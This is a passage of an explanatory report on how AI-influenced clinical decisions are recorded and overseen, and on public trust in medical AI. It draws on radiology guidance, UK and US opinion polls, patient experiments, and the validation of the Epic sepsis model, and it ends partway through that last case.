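# Public trust and oversight of AI in healthcare

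## AI in patient care and the records it leaves

Artificial intelligence in healthcare covers software that learns patterns from data and applies them to patients. It estimates which patients are likely to deteriorate, marks suspicious areas on scans, drafts letters and clinical notes, and helps insurers decide which care to pay for. In most of these uses, a clinician or claims reviewer still makes the final choice and can accept, change or ignore the software's score, flag or draft. An AI-influenced decision is any decision about care or coverage in which someone saw or used such an output, regardless of who made the final choice.

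AI tools are now common in healthcare. ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health technology policy, found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI (software that sorts patients into groups or gives them a risk score) built into their electronic record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. A survey of 2,174 US hospitals, summarised by the urgent-care journal JUCM, found that 31.5% had generative AI, which writes text, by 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a market-research poll of executives at 120 US health systems, 75% of which used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. In Britain, a 2025 survey of 2,108 family doctors found that 28% used AI (Royal College of General Practitioners, *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*; Healthcare Management, *Over quarter of GPs use AI*). These surveys count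 the organisations and people that have a tool, not the decisions made with it, so a hospital with one seldom-opened risk score counts the same as a hospital that runs AI on every scan.

### The claim and its links

AI-influenced decisions usually leave traces, but often not where a patient or an outside reviewer would look. The clinical record is the chart of notes, reports, orders and results that clinicians sign and patients can usually request. It may read exactly as if no software had been involved. The claim examined here is that unclear records of AI-influenced decisions weaken both oversight and public trust. Some professional bodies already act on a version of this claim. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, from the association of colorectal surgeons in Britain and Ireland, recommends that clinical records state the role and extent of AI in decisions and treatment.

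The claim is plausible, but it is a series of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The clinical record does not show the AI's part in the decision. Anyone with access can test this by opening charts.
2. Reviewers therefore cannot reconstruct how the decision came about. The test is to hand an investigator everything that the hospital and the developer hold, and see how far the investigator gets.
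3. Errors go uncorrected, and patients cannot challenge decisions that harmed them. Testing this takes counts of errors found and appeals won, with good records and with poor ones.
4. Public trust falls, or stays high where the AI does not merit it. Surveys can catch a fall. Catching misplaced trust also takes a measure of how well the AI performs.

Hospitals can sometimes oversee AI and keep patients' trust even when charts don't mention it. If a chart leaves out the AI, a technical log elsewhere may contain enough information to reconstruct the decision. A hospital may also catch a faulty model by following up its patients' outcomes, without reading any chart entries about AI. Patients who never learn that AI played a part in their care have no reason to trust their hospital less because of it, at least until a failure becomes public.

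### One chest X-ray

When a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain and has a chest X-ray, an AI tool may flag a possible pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), which a radiologist then confirms in a signed report. *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft from the Royal College of Radiologists for British departments, sets out the steps in between. The radiographer marks the examination as complete, which triggers the AI platform, a separately hosted system, to fetch the image from the hospital's archive and analyse it. The platform returns a marked image to the archive and a text finding to the system that manages the radiologists' worklists, then deletes its own copy. The study should reach the radiologist only after these steps, and the flag may have moved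 it up the queue.

The image archive may hold the X-ray with the AI's marking on it. One common format saves the marking as part of a new image, so it can't be switched off. Other formats store it as a layer that the viewing software can show or hide. Under the draft, a declaration beside the image would also list the abnormalities the algorithm looked for, with its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and specificity (the share of unaffected patients it does not flag). Radiologists can open the archive, as can other hospital doctors where local access rules allow. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that not all viewing software displays every format. A finding can therefore be in the archive without appearing on a particular screen.

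An audit log is an automatic technical record of what a system received, produced and displayed, and when. The amount of detail varies. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a working system for measuring liver fat on CT scans, whose developers kept a running database of every AI result and detailed logs of file transfers and processing times. Such logs serve quality control and research, and a ward doctor or patient would not normally see them. It may also be unclear who holds them. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) warns hospitals that audit trails may come from the platform supplier and not from the company that made the model.

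Patients and referring doctors read the radiologist's report, and whether it mentions the AI is largely a local choice. The American College of Radiology's 2026 guidance, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, tells practices to consider whether radiologists report the AI's output and any disagreement with it, and notes that some states may require them to report the output. It advises against communicating or permanently storing AI outputs that the radiologist has not worked into the normal reporting process. This is sensible because a ward doctor might act on a raw flag in the chart that no radiologist has checked. Followed strictly, though, the advice also lets an output disappear when the radiologist has reviewed and rejected it, and an investigator would want that output after a missed diagnosis. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the colorectal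 surgeons' recommendation, which patients may prefer. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, every patient who answered a survey on prostate biopsies wanted the AI's output on record.

Finally, model documentation is the developer's account of what the model is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. It contains nothing about the individual patient. Hospital staff can usually obtain it, and the Royal College of Radiologists wants suppliers to provide it as a short "model card". To connect it with one X-ray, a reviewer has to know which version of the software ran that day. British rules on medical radiation now require providers to keep an inventory of image-reading software, but they need only record the current version and the year it was installed. A department that records only this may be unable to tell whether an X-ray from March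 of that year went through the old version or the new one. The American College of Radiology asks for the deployment date.

The trade outlet Health Imaging reports a proposal to sort AI results into levels: data for monitoring the software, images and data that only radiologists see, and an archive open to the patient and the care team.

These records don't show whether the flag changed the radiologist's mind. The radiologist may have seen the pneumothorax before looking at the flag, missed it until the flag prompted a second look, or doubted the flag but deferred to it. The marked image and signed sentence could be the same in all three cases. A log of when the marking appeared on screen and when the draft report changed would narrow the possibilities, but it would not capture a first opinion that the radiologist never wrote down. Ordinary practice makes that opinion hard to get. The Royal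 College of Radiologists' draft calls for AI results to be ready before a radiologist starts reading, which is convenient but rules out a before-and-after comparison. It recommends hiding the AI results until the reader has formed a view only for trainees, and for educational reasons.

Hospitals can estimate the effect of AI across many patients. The Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance describes an audit that starts in "shadow mode", with the AI running but its results hidden from clinicians. Experts then review the cases that the AI flagged and the reports missed, and divide the number they confirm by the total number of confirmed cases. If there were 200 confirmed pneumothoraces and the AI caught 10 that the reports had missed, it could have raised detection by 5 percentage points. The comparison is harder to interpret after the hospital switches the AI on. The guidance allows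 auditors to use the radiologist's report as the reference standard where nothing better exists, but a radiologist who has seen the AI's flag is no longer an independent check on it. Even a sound audit measures only the effect across the group and does not show what happened in a particular patient's case.

### Three ways a record can fail

AI use sometimes leaves no record. In the survey of British GPs reported by Healthcare Management, 11% used AI tools they had found themselves, and another 4% used both such tools and ones from their practice. If a GP puts a question to a chatbot on a personal phone and writes nothing down, the practice has no chart entry or log of it. The Royal College of Radiologists gives an illustrative case in which a child with bleeding in the skull has a head scan at a hospital where an AI tool moves urgent scans up the list. The tool is for adults only, so it does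 not flag the scan. The radiographer notices the abnormality but says nothing, assuming the AI will deal with it, and the report comes hours late. Strictly, this is not an AI-influenced decision, because there was no output for anyone to see, but the radiographer would presumably have spoken up if the hospital had never bought the tool.

When a record gives no reasons, a reviewer can establish that AI was used but cannot judge how anyone used it. For example, the archive may show the flag and the report may show the finding, but nothing explains why the radiologist agreed. The software's output can be just as hard to explain. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) criticises proprietary models because a hospital may be unable to verify the basis of a recommendation, or to tell whether the model's behaviour has changed since its last evaluation.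 Asking clinicians to write down their reasons would help somewhat, but it would take time, and radiologists who had to do so dozens of times a shift would probably give cursory reasons.

Some of the records that AI leaves are never reviewed. ASTP found that most US hospitals evaluate their predictive models for accuracy and bias, but fewer evaluate all or most of them. In England, some NHS trusts lack the tools for large-scale automated audit, though the Royal College of Radiologists thinks a targeted manual review can work on a smaller scale. Its guidance describes a site where the AI tripled the share of studies it marked for recall, to nearly half, after a routine software upgrade to the mammography equipment. Staff noticed the fault, which was visible only as a pattern across many records, and recalibrated the AI.

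### Oversight and automation bias

Meaningful oversight is review by people who have the information, skill, time and authority to notice an AI error and change the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of what that takes. Overseers must have access to the relevant signals, notice them and interpret them correctly. They also need the permission, expertise and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. Oversight succeeds if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm; having a reviewer present is not enough. In the chest X-ray example, oversight would fail if a radiologist had the image and the flag and knew the tool's weaknesses but had only ten seconds to spend, or if a junior doctor suspected that the flag was wrong but could not change the report.

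Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects a single output. In systemic oversight, a safety team watches for error patterns over weeks, and in compliance oversight, a hospital's compliance officer or a regulator enforces rules. The radiologist can do much of this work with the image alone, so a poor record does relatively little harm at that layer. The safety team and the regulator are not present when the scan is read, so nearly everything they know comes from logs, reports and complaints. In their example of AI-assisted head scans, Gaube and colleagues list incomplete logging among the ways these groups' tools can fail. If unclear records do weaken oversight, they should do so mainly in the systemic and compliance layers.

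A signature is poor evidence that any of the conditions were met. British radiologists remain legally responsible for reading an image whether or not they used AI, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' draft, so a signed report shows who is responsible for it, but not how closely anyone examined the image. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

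Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere, makes the illusion harder to spot. A radiologist may accept a false flag, or may look less carefully at an unflagged image and miss something. Time pressure makes both errors more likely, and in experiments human overseers have repeatedly approved wrong outputs. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends tracking how often the AI and the radiologist disagree, and suggests that a rise from 3% to 8% over two audits could prompt a review. A rise is informative, but automation bias makes a steadily low rate ambiguous, because an excellent tool and a deferential radiologist would both produce one.

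### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that patients hold, while trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would make that trust deserved. A hospital can have either without the other. In *How to trust intelligently*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) argues that trust is well placed in matters where the other party is reliable, competent and honest. More trust is therefore a poor goal, since people also trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

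It is unclear whether software can be trusted in this sense. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a view on which trust involves a commitment by the trusted party, which is why people feel betrayed by a broken promise but not by bad weather. A pneumothorax detector makes no commitment, but the radiologist who signs the report does, as does the hospital that chose the detector and undertook to check it. On this view, patients' trust in "medical AI" is largely trust in those people and institutions, and it is well placed only if they do the checking.

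If better records reveal that an AI tool performs badly, patients ought to trust it less, so a drop in trust is not harmful in itself. Steady trust is not reassuring where patients do not know that the tool exists. Gresham College's lecture on audit, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, makes the general point that good audit reveals untrustworthiness as readily as trustworthiness, and so gives people grounds for refusing trust as well as for giving it.

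Opening the records to the public doesn't guarantee much either. The essay *Which comes first* observes that many people will never find what an institution publishes, or will find it obscure. A shop that takes back unwanted goods without questions gives its customers better evidence that it can be trusted than a published document would. Few patients could use an audit log. A hospital's nearest equivalent to the shop's policy might be to offer a second reading on request, by a radiologist who has not seen the AI's flag.

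## What people say about medical AI and how they react when told of it

Patients need to know that AI helped read a scan before they can ask for a second reading on that basis, but many are unsure whether AI has been used in their care. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults whether, to the best of their knowledge, doctors or other healthcare providers had used AI in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. The share who were unsure was similar among people with a postgraduate degree (48%) and those with no more than a high school education (46%).

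Most people want to be told when a provider uses AI in their care, with 72% calling this extremely or very important. When Pew asked about particular tasks, 81% wanted to be told about AI that analyses scans or makes a diagnosis, 72% about AI that takes notes during an appointment, and 56% about AI that schedules appointments. Just over half (53%) said they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI, and 63% would like more say, three times the share who were comfortable with the say they had.

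British answers are similar. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a late-March Focaldata poll of 2,093 UK adults about four possible NHS uses of AI: suggesting diagnoses from test results, writing up appointments, flagging concerns on X-rays, and deciding a patient's place in the queue. For each use, 58% to 63% said the NHS should tell patients in advance and let them opt out. Including those who wanted notice without an opt-out, 75% to 79% wanted patients to be told. The NHS has no duty to offer an opt-out from AI that helps clinicians deliver care, and would struggle to offer one for some uses. A GP can switch off a note-taking tool for one appointment, but a patient who opts out of AI triage still needs a place in a queue that the AI has ordered for everyone else.

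People can badly misjudge how common medical AI is. When King's College London asked half its sample what share of GPs use AI in clinical decisions, the median guess was 39%, but a 2025 survey of GPs found that 8% did. Americans may instead underestimate its use, since only 16% are aware of any AI in their own care, although most US hospitals have some. In both countries, people's feelings about medical AI must come largely from the news, chatbots they use themselves and their general view of technology, and little from their own medical care.

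### Trust, comfort, openness and support

Polls on medical AI measure several attitudes that are easy to confuse. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026), which develops governance guidance for US health systems, asked whether AI makes people trust healthcare more or less. That question covers the whole system, so someone could answer "less" and still trust their own doctor completely.

Comfort is a feeling about one's own treatment, and it differs from trust, since a patient can be uncomfortable about an operation and still trust the surgeon. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) uses the same June survey to report how comfortable Americans would be if their own provider used AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford-led survey that also asked about comfort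 but let people answer "neutral". *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026), an article in the trade outlet Healthcare Dive, reports a Gallup poll that asked how comfortable people would be if a clinician could review and override the AI.

Being open to something requires less than being comfortable with it, because people can be willing to try something that makes them nervous. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) asked whether people were open to AI as part of their care. The British polls mostly measure support, which is closer to a judgement on policy. King's College London asked whether people support or oppose "the NHS using AI to help doctors" and other staff with clinical decisions. The Health Foundation, in *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), asked about support for AI in patient care, such as diagnosing illness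 and recommending treatment.

| Poll | Who answered, and when | Attitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yam and colleagues (Pew) | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June 2026 | Comfort with AI in own care | 30% comfortable, 60% uncomfortable |
| Handler and colleagues | US adults, published October 2026 | Comfort with providers using AI | About 25% comfortable, nearly a third neutral |
| Vaidya (Gallup) | US adults, reported November 2026 | Comfort if a clinician can override | Over half comfortable |
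| Ohio State Wexner Medical Center | 1,007 US adults, 16–20 January 2026 | Openness to AI as part of care | 42% open |
| CHAI (NORC) | US adults, published January 2026 | Effect of AI on trust in healthcare | 51% trust it less, 12% more |
| King's College London | 2,093 UK adults, 24–30 March 2026 | Support for AI in NHS clinical decisions | 37% support, 38% oppose |
| The Health Foundation | 8,000 UK public aged 16 and over, 30 July–1 October 2025 | Support for AI in patient care | 54% support, 33% do not |

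British support probably did not collapse within six months, despite the difference between the last two rows. King's College London offered the option "neither support nor oppose", and 23% chose it. In the Health Foundation's poll, 87% took a side. Among respondents who took a side, support was 49% in the King's College London poll and 62% in the Health Foundation's, so the middle option accounts for only part of the gap. The rest could come from the different wording, the online panels that supplied the respondents, or a real change of mind, but the two polls don't provide enough information to separate these explanations.

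Changes within a single poll are better evidence, but the results are mixed. Ohio State's measure of openness fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%. The poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so if the earlier sample was about as large, a change of more than five points is unlikely to be chance. Ravi Tripathi, the medical centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the fall to the usual cycle of hype and expects a recovery within two to five years, though the poll included no question about people's reasons. In Britain, the Health Foundation found that the share expecting AI to improve the quality of care rose from 33% in 2024 to 38% in 2025, while support for AI in patient care stayed at 54%. Answers to Pew's question about health outcomes barely changed between 2022 and 2026, with Americans now split between better (37%), worse (36%) and not much difference (26%). Gallup reports that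 patients are becoming more comfortable with AI.

Even when a poll repeats a question, the results can be misleading if the permitted answers change. In an earlier Pew poll of 11,004 adults, reported by IT-Online, 60% were uncomfortable with their provider relying on AI and 39% were comfortable. In 2026, 60% were still uncomfortable, but only 30% were comfortable. This nine-point drop may partly reflect a change in the answer options, since the earlier answers add up to 99% and the later ones to 90%. If Pew added a "not sure" option, some people who would once have picked "comfortable" may have chosen it instead.

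The samples also have limits. Pew recruits its panel by post from randomly chosen addresses, which is among the best methods pollsters have, and 86% of the panel members it approached in June answered. But the response rate is 3% when everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it is counted, according to *Methodology* (Pasquini, 2026). Weighting corrects for age, education and similar traits. It can't fully correct for a reluctance to deal with institutions, and people who ignore letters from pollsters may also be warier of hospitals. The two British polls relied mainly on online panels that people choose to join, which may over-represent those at ease with technology. The Health Foundation partly made up for this by telephoning 240 people at risk of digital exclusion.

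Many people have not made up their minds. Handler and colleagues found that 44% were neutral about physicians using AI to generate a second opinion, and 40% chose the midpoint when asked whether they trusted AI or clinicians more as a source of health information. If a survey offered no neutral option, these people would choose whichever side the wording favoured.

### The task and the human check

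People's support for medical AI depends on the task. Pew asked about eight tasks and let respondents choose between AI working alone, AI with a final human review, and no AI. For translation, 26% would let AI work alone, 52% wanted a human review and 12% wanted no AI. About half or more would accept AI that analyses scans or explains lab results if a person reviewed its work. Decisions on insurance claims had the least support, with 46% wanting no AI and 5% willing to let it decide alone. In Britain, the Health Foundation found 66% support for administrative uses such as sending letters and planning staff rotas, 12 points more than for patient care.

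These answers seem inconsistent with Pew's finding, from the same week, that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care. Pew's comfort question covered diagnosis and treatment together and did not specify who would make the final decision. Many of the same people must have said yes when asked about one task at a time, with human review on offer. Similarly, over half of Gallup's respondents were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions because a clinician could overrule it, even though such AI sounds more drastic than anything in Pew's question.

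The Health Foundation directly tested whether human review affects support for medical AI, which comparisons between polls can only suggest. It described six uses of AI to all its respondents, but told half of them that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that nobody was meant to. It assigned the two versions at random, so the difference in support must come from the check. Support fell markedly without one, most of all for diagnosis and treatment. When staff would check an AI's choice of medicine or treatment, 50% were happy for the NHS to use it and 35% were not, a modest lead that depended on the check.

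Some people would accept AI making decisions about their care without professional review, but only in certain circumstances. King's College London asked people when they would be comfortable with this, and 36% said never. Others chose one or more circumstances: minor conditions (27%), proof that the AI was as accurate as professionals (23%), or a large cut in waiting times (16%). The Health Foundation's respondents were stricter when asked to choose between a human check and quick results, with 70% putting the check first.

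Support for human review would probably be lower if surveys described the review as it happens on a busy ward. Respondents read that someone would check the AI, and presumably pictured a competent person with enough time. But the reviewer could also be a radiologist with ten seconds for each image, or a doctor who has stopped questioning the software. An experiment by King's College London hints at the effect of adding such detail. Half the sample chose between an AI system and "a doctor", and the other half between an AI system and "a doctor at the end of a long and busy shift". For predicting which patients were most at risk of a stroke, trust in the doctor was 58% in the first group and 45% in the second. The share who trusted the AI more was only slightly higher in the second group, at 18% compared with 13%, so most of the lost trust in the doctor did not become trust in the AI.

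Asked about an NHS-approved AI system that contradicted their doctor's diagnosis, 55% of respondents wanted a second doctor's review before anyone made a decision, 26% wanted their own doctor to have the final say, and 7% would follow the AI if evidence showed it was more accurate. Hospitals would find it hard to provide that second review unless staff noticed and recorded disagreements, which current guidance on radiology reports leaves largely to local choice.

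Insurance is an exception, as CHAI found that trust in insurance uses of AI stayed at about 28% even when a clinician reviewed the output. This is likely because patients doubt the insurer's motives more than the software's accuracy. A reviewer employed by the insurer can catch the software's mistakes but does little to reassure someone who thinks the company wants to refuse the claim.

### Stated wishes and reactions

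People's stated views on medical AI can differ from their behavior. In Ohio State's survey, 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional, more than the 42% who were open to AI in their care. Control may explain part of the difference. People who consult a chatbot choose to do so, and they can see its answer and ignore it. Patients usually have none of those options when their hospital runs a risk score.

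People's predictions about their own trust need the same caution. More than 80% of CHAI's respondents said that clear accountability measures would increase their trust. But nobody had described those measures in detail, and respondents had little apparent reason to say that accountability would make no difference. CHAI also develops tools for AI governance, so it has some stake in the result. It would take an experiment to show whether real measures change how patients feel about a real hospital.

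In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) measured patients' choices between AI devices. They recruited 340 US patients from a registry of research volunteers and asked them to imagine that their provider had recommended a smartwatch and app that used AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots. Each participant saw 16 pairs of information labels for such devices and, for each pair, picked the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight facts, which changed independently of one another so that the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choices.

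Four facts had the largest effects on trust. Participants were 19.3 percentage points more likely to trust a device if its label mentioned regulatory approval. High accuracy, compared with low, added 16.6 points, a statement that the patient's own provider had verified the results added 15.5, and information on what the AI improved over usual care added 14.1. Of the four, the provider's involvement had the largest effect on willingness to use the device, at 17.9 points, and regulatory approval had the smallest, at 13.3. An endorsement by medical experts added only 7.3 points to trust, and evidence from outside the developer's own test data added 2.8.

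A label that described proactive safety auditing had no measurable advantage in trust over one that described reactive auditing (estimated effect 0.08 points, with an uncertainty range of about −2 to 2). The difference matters a great deal to safety teams, because a proactive audit looks for faults before patients are harmed. Patients either did not see the difference or did not care about it. This suggests that hospitals will not gain much trust by explaining the details of their monitoring, even where the monitoring is what makes the tool safe. It does not show that auditing is irrelevant to trust, because both labels described some form of it.

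The numbers can't be ranked directly against each other because participants compared a good device with a worse one for accuracy, but a reassuring statement with no statement for approval and provider oversight. They also had to choose one of two devices, so someone who trusted neither still counted as trusting one more. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues removed that constraint by asking participants to rate four labels shown one at a time. The same four facts raised the odds of a higher rating for trust or intended use by between 47% and 73%. A 50% increase in the odds would turn a 50% chance into a 60% chance. Participants agreed in 71% of the ratings that they would trust the device's results, and in 63% that they would seek a second opinion, so many evidently saw no conflict between trusting a result and having someone check it.

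A hospital could misuse these findings. If the words "verified by your provider" raise trust by 15 points, they will do so whether the provider studies each result or clicks through a hundred of them. The added trust is deserved only in the first case, and patients can't tell which case is theirs. Regulatory approval could mislead patients in the same way, since they may take it to mean more than the regulator intended.

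Everyone in this study knew that the device used AI, so it measures which facts help once people know, not how they react to finding out. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) examined that reaction in an experiment at Duke University on AI-written replies to patients' messages, and found that disclosing the use of AI slightly reduced satisfaction with the reply. Consistent with this, CHAI concludes from its survey that disclosure may lower trust in some cases if it comes without an explanation of oversight, accountability and patient protections.

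Patients can want to be told that AI was used in a message and still like the message less once they know. Similarly, people who ask about the ingredients of a meal may enjoy it less after hearing the answer, but they would still object if the restaurant lied. This does give hospitals an incentive not to disclose AI use, because a manager who judges a messaging tool by patient satisfaction would find that satisfaction is higher when patients aren't told.

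Even a small drop in ratings may matter, because patients who think less of a message may be less inclined to follow its advice, and clinicians who expect complaints may avoid a useful tool. Averages can also hide very different reactions. On a five-point scale, a fall of 0.1 in the average could mean that one patient in ten marked the reply down by a single point, or that one in forty went from the top of the scale to the bottom. The second case would deserve much more attention, because those few patients might stop writing to their doctor.

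Even so, a small drop in satisfaction is a weak reason not to tell patients that AI wrote a reply. When patients don't know, their higher scores partly reflect a false belief that a doctor wrote to them. When scores drop after disclosure, some patients may be making a reasonable adjustment, of the kind that intelligent trust requires, while others may be marking down a good answer out of prejudice. Satisfaction scores don't show which is happening. Patients might also find out later from someone else, which could harm the hospital far more than disclosure would have, although that is a guess. The drop is a better reason to improve the disclosure. It could add that a named clinician read and corrected the AI's draft, provided that this is true. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this would help, but they come from labels for a heart monitor, and disclosure in a reply to a worried patient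 may work differently.

### Who is wary

Opinions of medical AI differ by income and education more consistently than by almost any other factor. In Pew's survey, 55% of upper-income Americans expected AI to lead to better health outcomes, compared with 25% of lower-income Americans. The Health Foundation found the same pattern in Britain. Among households headed by casual or lowest-grade workers or dependent on state benefits, 22% expected AI to improve care and 28% expected it to make care worse. This was the only social group in which pessimists outnumbered optimists. Handler and colleagues report that 46.3% of US college graduates favoured physicians using AI for second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people without a high school diploma. They found no statistically significant differences by political affiliation, insurance status or general health.

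People who have experience of AI in healthcare tend to be more positive about it. In the same survey, 36.6% of people who had used AI for healthcare trusted it a lot or a great deal to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of those who had not. As Handler and colleagues acknowledge, people who already like AI are more likely to try it, so this does not show that use builds trust. King's College London found a similar gap. Of the 171 people who said that a GP or other professional had used a chatbot in a consultation with them, 54% had been comfortable with it, while only 24% of everyone else thought they would be. The experience may be less alarming than people expect, or professionals may use chatbots openly only with patients who seem unlikely to mind.

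Young adults are more hostile to medical AI than their familiarity with the technology would suggest. In the US, the share of under-30s who expect AI to worsen health outcomes rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while people over 65 became more hopeful. In Britain, 49% of 18-to-24-year-olds opposed AI in clinical decisions, compared with 36% of people aged 65 and over. The British figure for young adults is based on only 222 people, so it could be off by about seven points even in a perfectly random sample, but the similar American result makes it less likely that the age gap is due to chance.

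Older people's acceptance of AI seems to depend more on a doctor's involvement than younger people's does. King's College London found that 47% of over-65s thought a professional would always have to review AI decisions, compared with 21% of the youngest adults. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a statement that a provider had verified the results raised willingness to use the device by 30 points among people aged 55 or over and by about 14 among those under 35. Older patients may accept AI because they assume a doctor remains in charge, in which case they have the most to lose when the doctor's review is only a formality.

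British women are warier than men of medical AI on almost every measure, though the King's College London survey did not establish why. In that survey, 46% of women and 30% of men opposed its clinical use, and 58% of women and 39% of men expected AI to worsen patients' relationships with the people who treat them.

The wish for disclosure varies by race. In a Pew Research Center survey, 84% of White adults said a provider should tell patients if AI helps explain their lab results, compared with 77% of Asian, 75% of Hispanic and 65% of Black adults. Lower demand for disclosure does not mean approval of AI. The shares of Black and Hispanic adults who expect AI to worsen health outcomes have risen by 12 and 11 points since 2022. Pew's figures do not establish why fewer people in some groups want disclosure, but some may see little use in being told about something they cannot change, or may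 doubt that the explanation would be honest.

In Zhu and colleagues' study, mentioning regulatory approval raised willingness to use the device by 20 points among people with high health literacy, but by only 6 among those with low health literacy. The sample leaned heavily towards the first group, as 78% had at least a bachelor's degree. A written notice could therefore help most the patients who are already fairly comfortable and do little for the others. A conversation with a nurse may work better for those patients, though it costs more and leaves no record unless the nurse writes one.

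### Whether better records raise trust

Hardly anyone has tested whether better records of AI-influenced decisions make patients trust their care more. The surveys measure whether people want to be told about AI, but telling patients is separate from keeping records. A hospital could tell every patient about AI through a waiting-room poster or a privacy notice on its website and never mention it in their charts, or it could keep excellent logs that no patient hears about. Some patients in the survey on prostate biopsies wanted the AI's output on record, but that preference doesn't show how such a record would affect their trust.

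Pew's results give some indication that disclosure alone doesn't tell people enough. Of those who said a provider had used AI in their care, 22% felt they understood how it was used very or extremely well, and 32% not too well or not at all. A clearer record might help the second group if it was written for them and they read it. The Health Foundation asked its respondents to choose between having AI tools that are as accurate as possible and being able to explain why a tool produced its results, and they split exactly in half. That is more interest in reasons than one might expect from people who are not doctors or lawyers, and it gives some support for keeping records that include them.

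A hospital could test directly how such disclosure affects trust by giving half its patients the usual radiology report and the other half a report with two added sentences on what the AI flagged and how the radiologist assessed it. Researchers could compare trust in the two groups and count how many patients noticed the sentences, understood them or asked for a second reading. Some of the reports would have to include AI mistakes that the radiologist corrected. If trust rose only when the AI had been right, the added sentences would be serving as advertising. The most useful result would be that patients came to trust accurate tools more and poor ones less.

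Such a trial would still miss the effect of records on error correction, which may be their main effect on trust. Records help reviewers find errors, and patients who never read a log might still come to trust a hospital that finds and fixes its errors. This effect would take years to appear and would be hard to separate from everything else that shapes a hospital's reputation. It would be most visible after something had gone wrong, when patients have a concrete reason to ask what happened. Experiments on blame after a missed diagnosis try to approximate that moment with imagined scenarios, but their participants have not been harmed and do not have to return to the same hospital.

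Surveys so far show that many people are uneasy about medical AI, that most want to know when clinicians use it, and that a human check makes it more acceptable. They do not show that poor records caused the unease. Nearly half of Americans are unsure whether AI has ever played a part in their care, so poor records may even be sustaining trust by depriving patients of the information they would need to withdraw it.

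## The Epic sepsis warning and how hospitals check their software

Patients who worry about medical AI usually can't find out how accurate their hospital's software is. Hospitals haven't always known either, and the best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a major US supplier of electronic record software, released the model in 2018 to warn staff that a patient was at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors try to treat sepsis early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

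The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, using a regression formula that multiplies values from the patient's record by fixed weights and combines the results. At the hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study, it recalculated the score every 15 minutes for everyone in the emergency department or on a ward. When the score crossed a threshold, staff received an alert and had to decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. In the two county emergency departments studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), physicians saw an alert at a score of 6.

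Hospitals could store these scores alongside the times of blood cultures and antibiotic orders, and those with a good analyst could later work out whether the alerts had come early enough to help. A patient who requested the chart would see the antibiotics but might not be able to tell whether an alert had prompted the order.

When hospitals turned the model on, they had a fact sheet from Epic that listed its accuracy as 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. These figures are the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect model 100%.

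### The Michigan study

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). They left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, because staff learn nothing new from these.

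The AUC was 63%. MedCity News (2021) misread this as the share of patients the model classified correctly. That share is a poor measure for an uncommon condition, because software that never raised an alert would classify more than nine in ten patients correctly.

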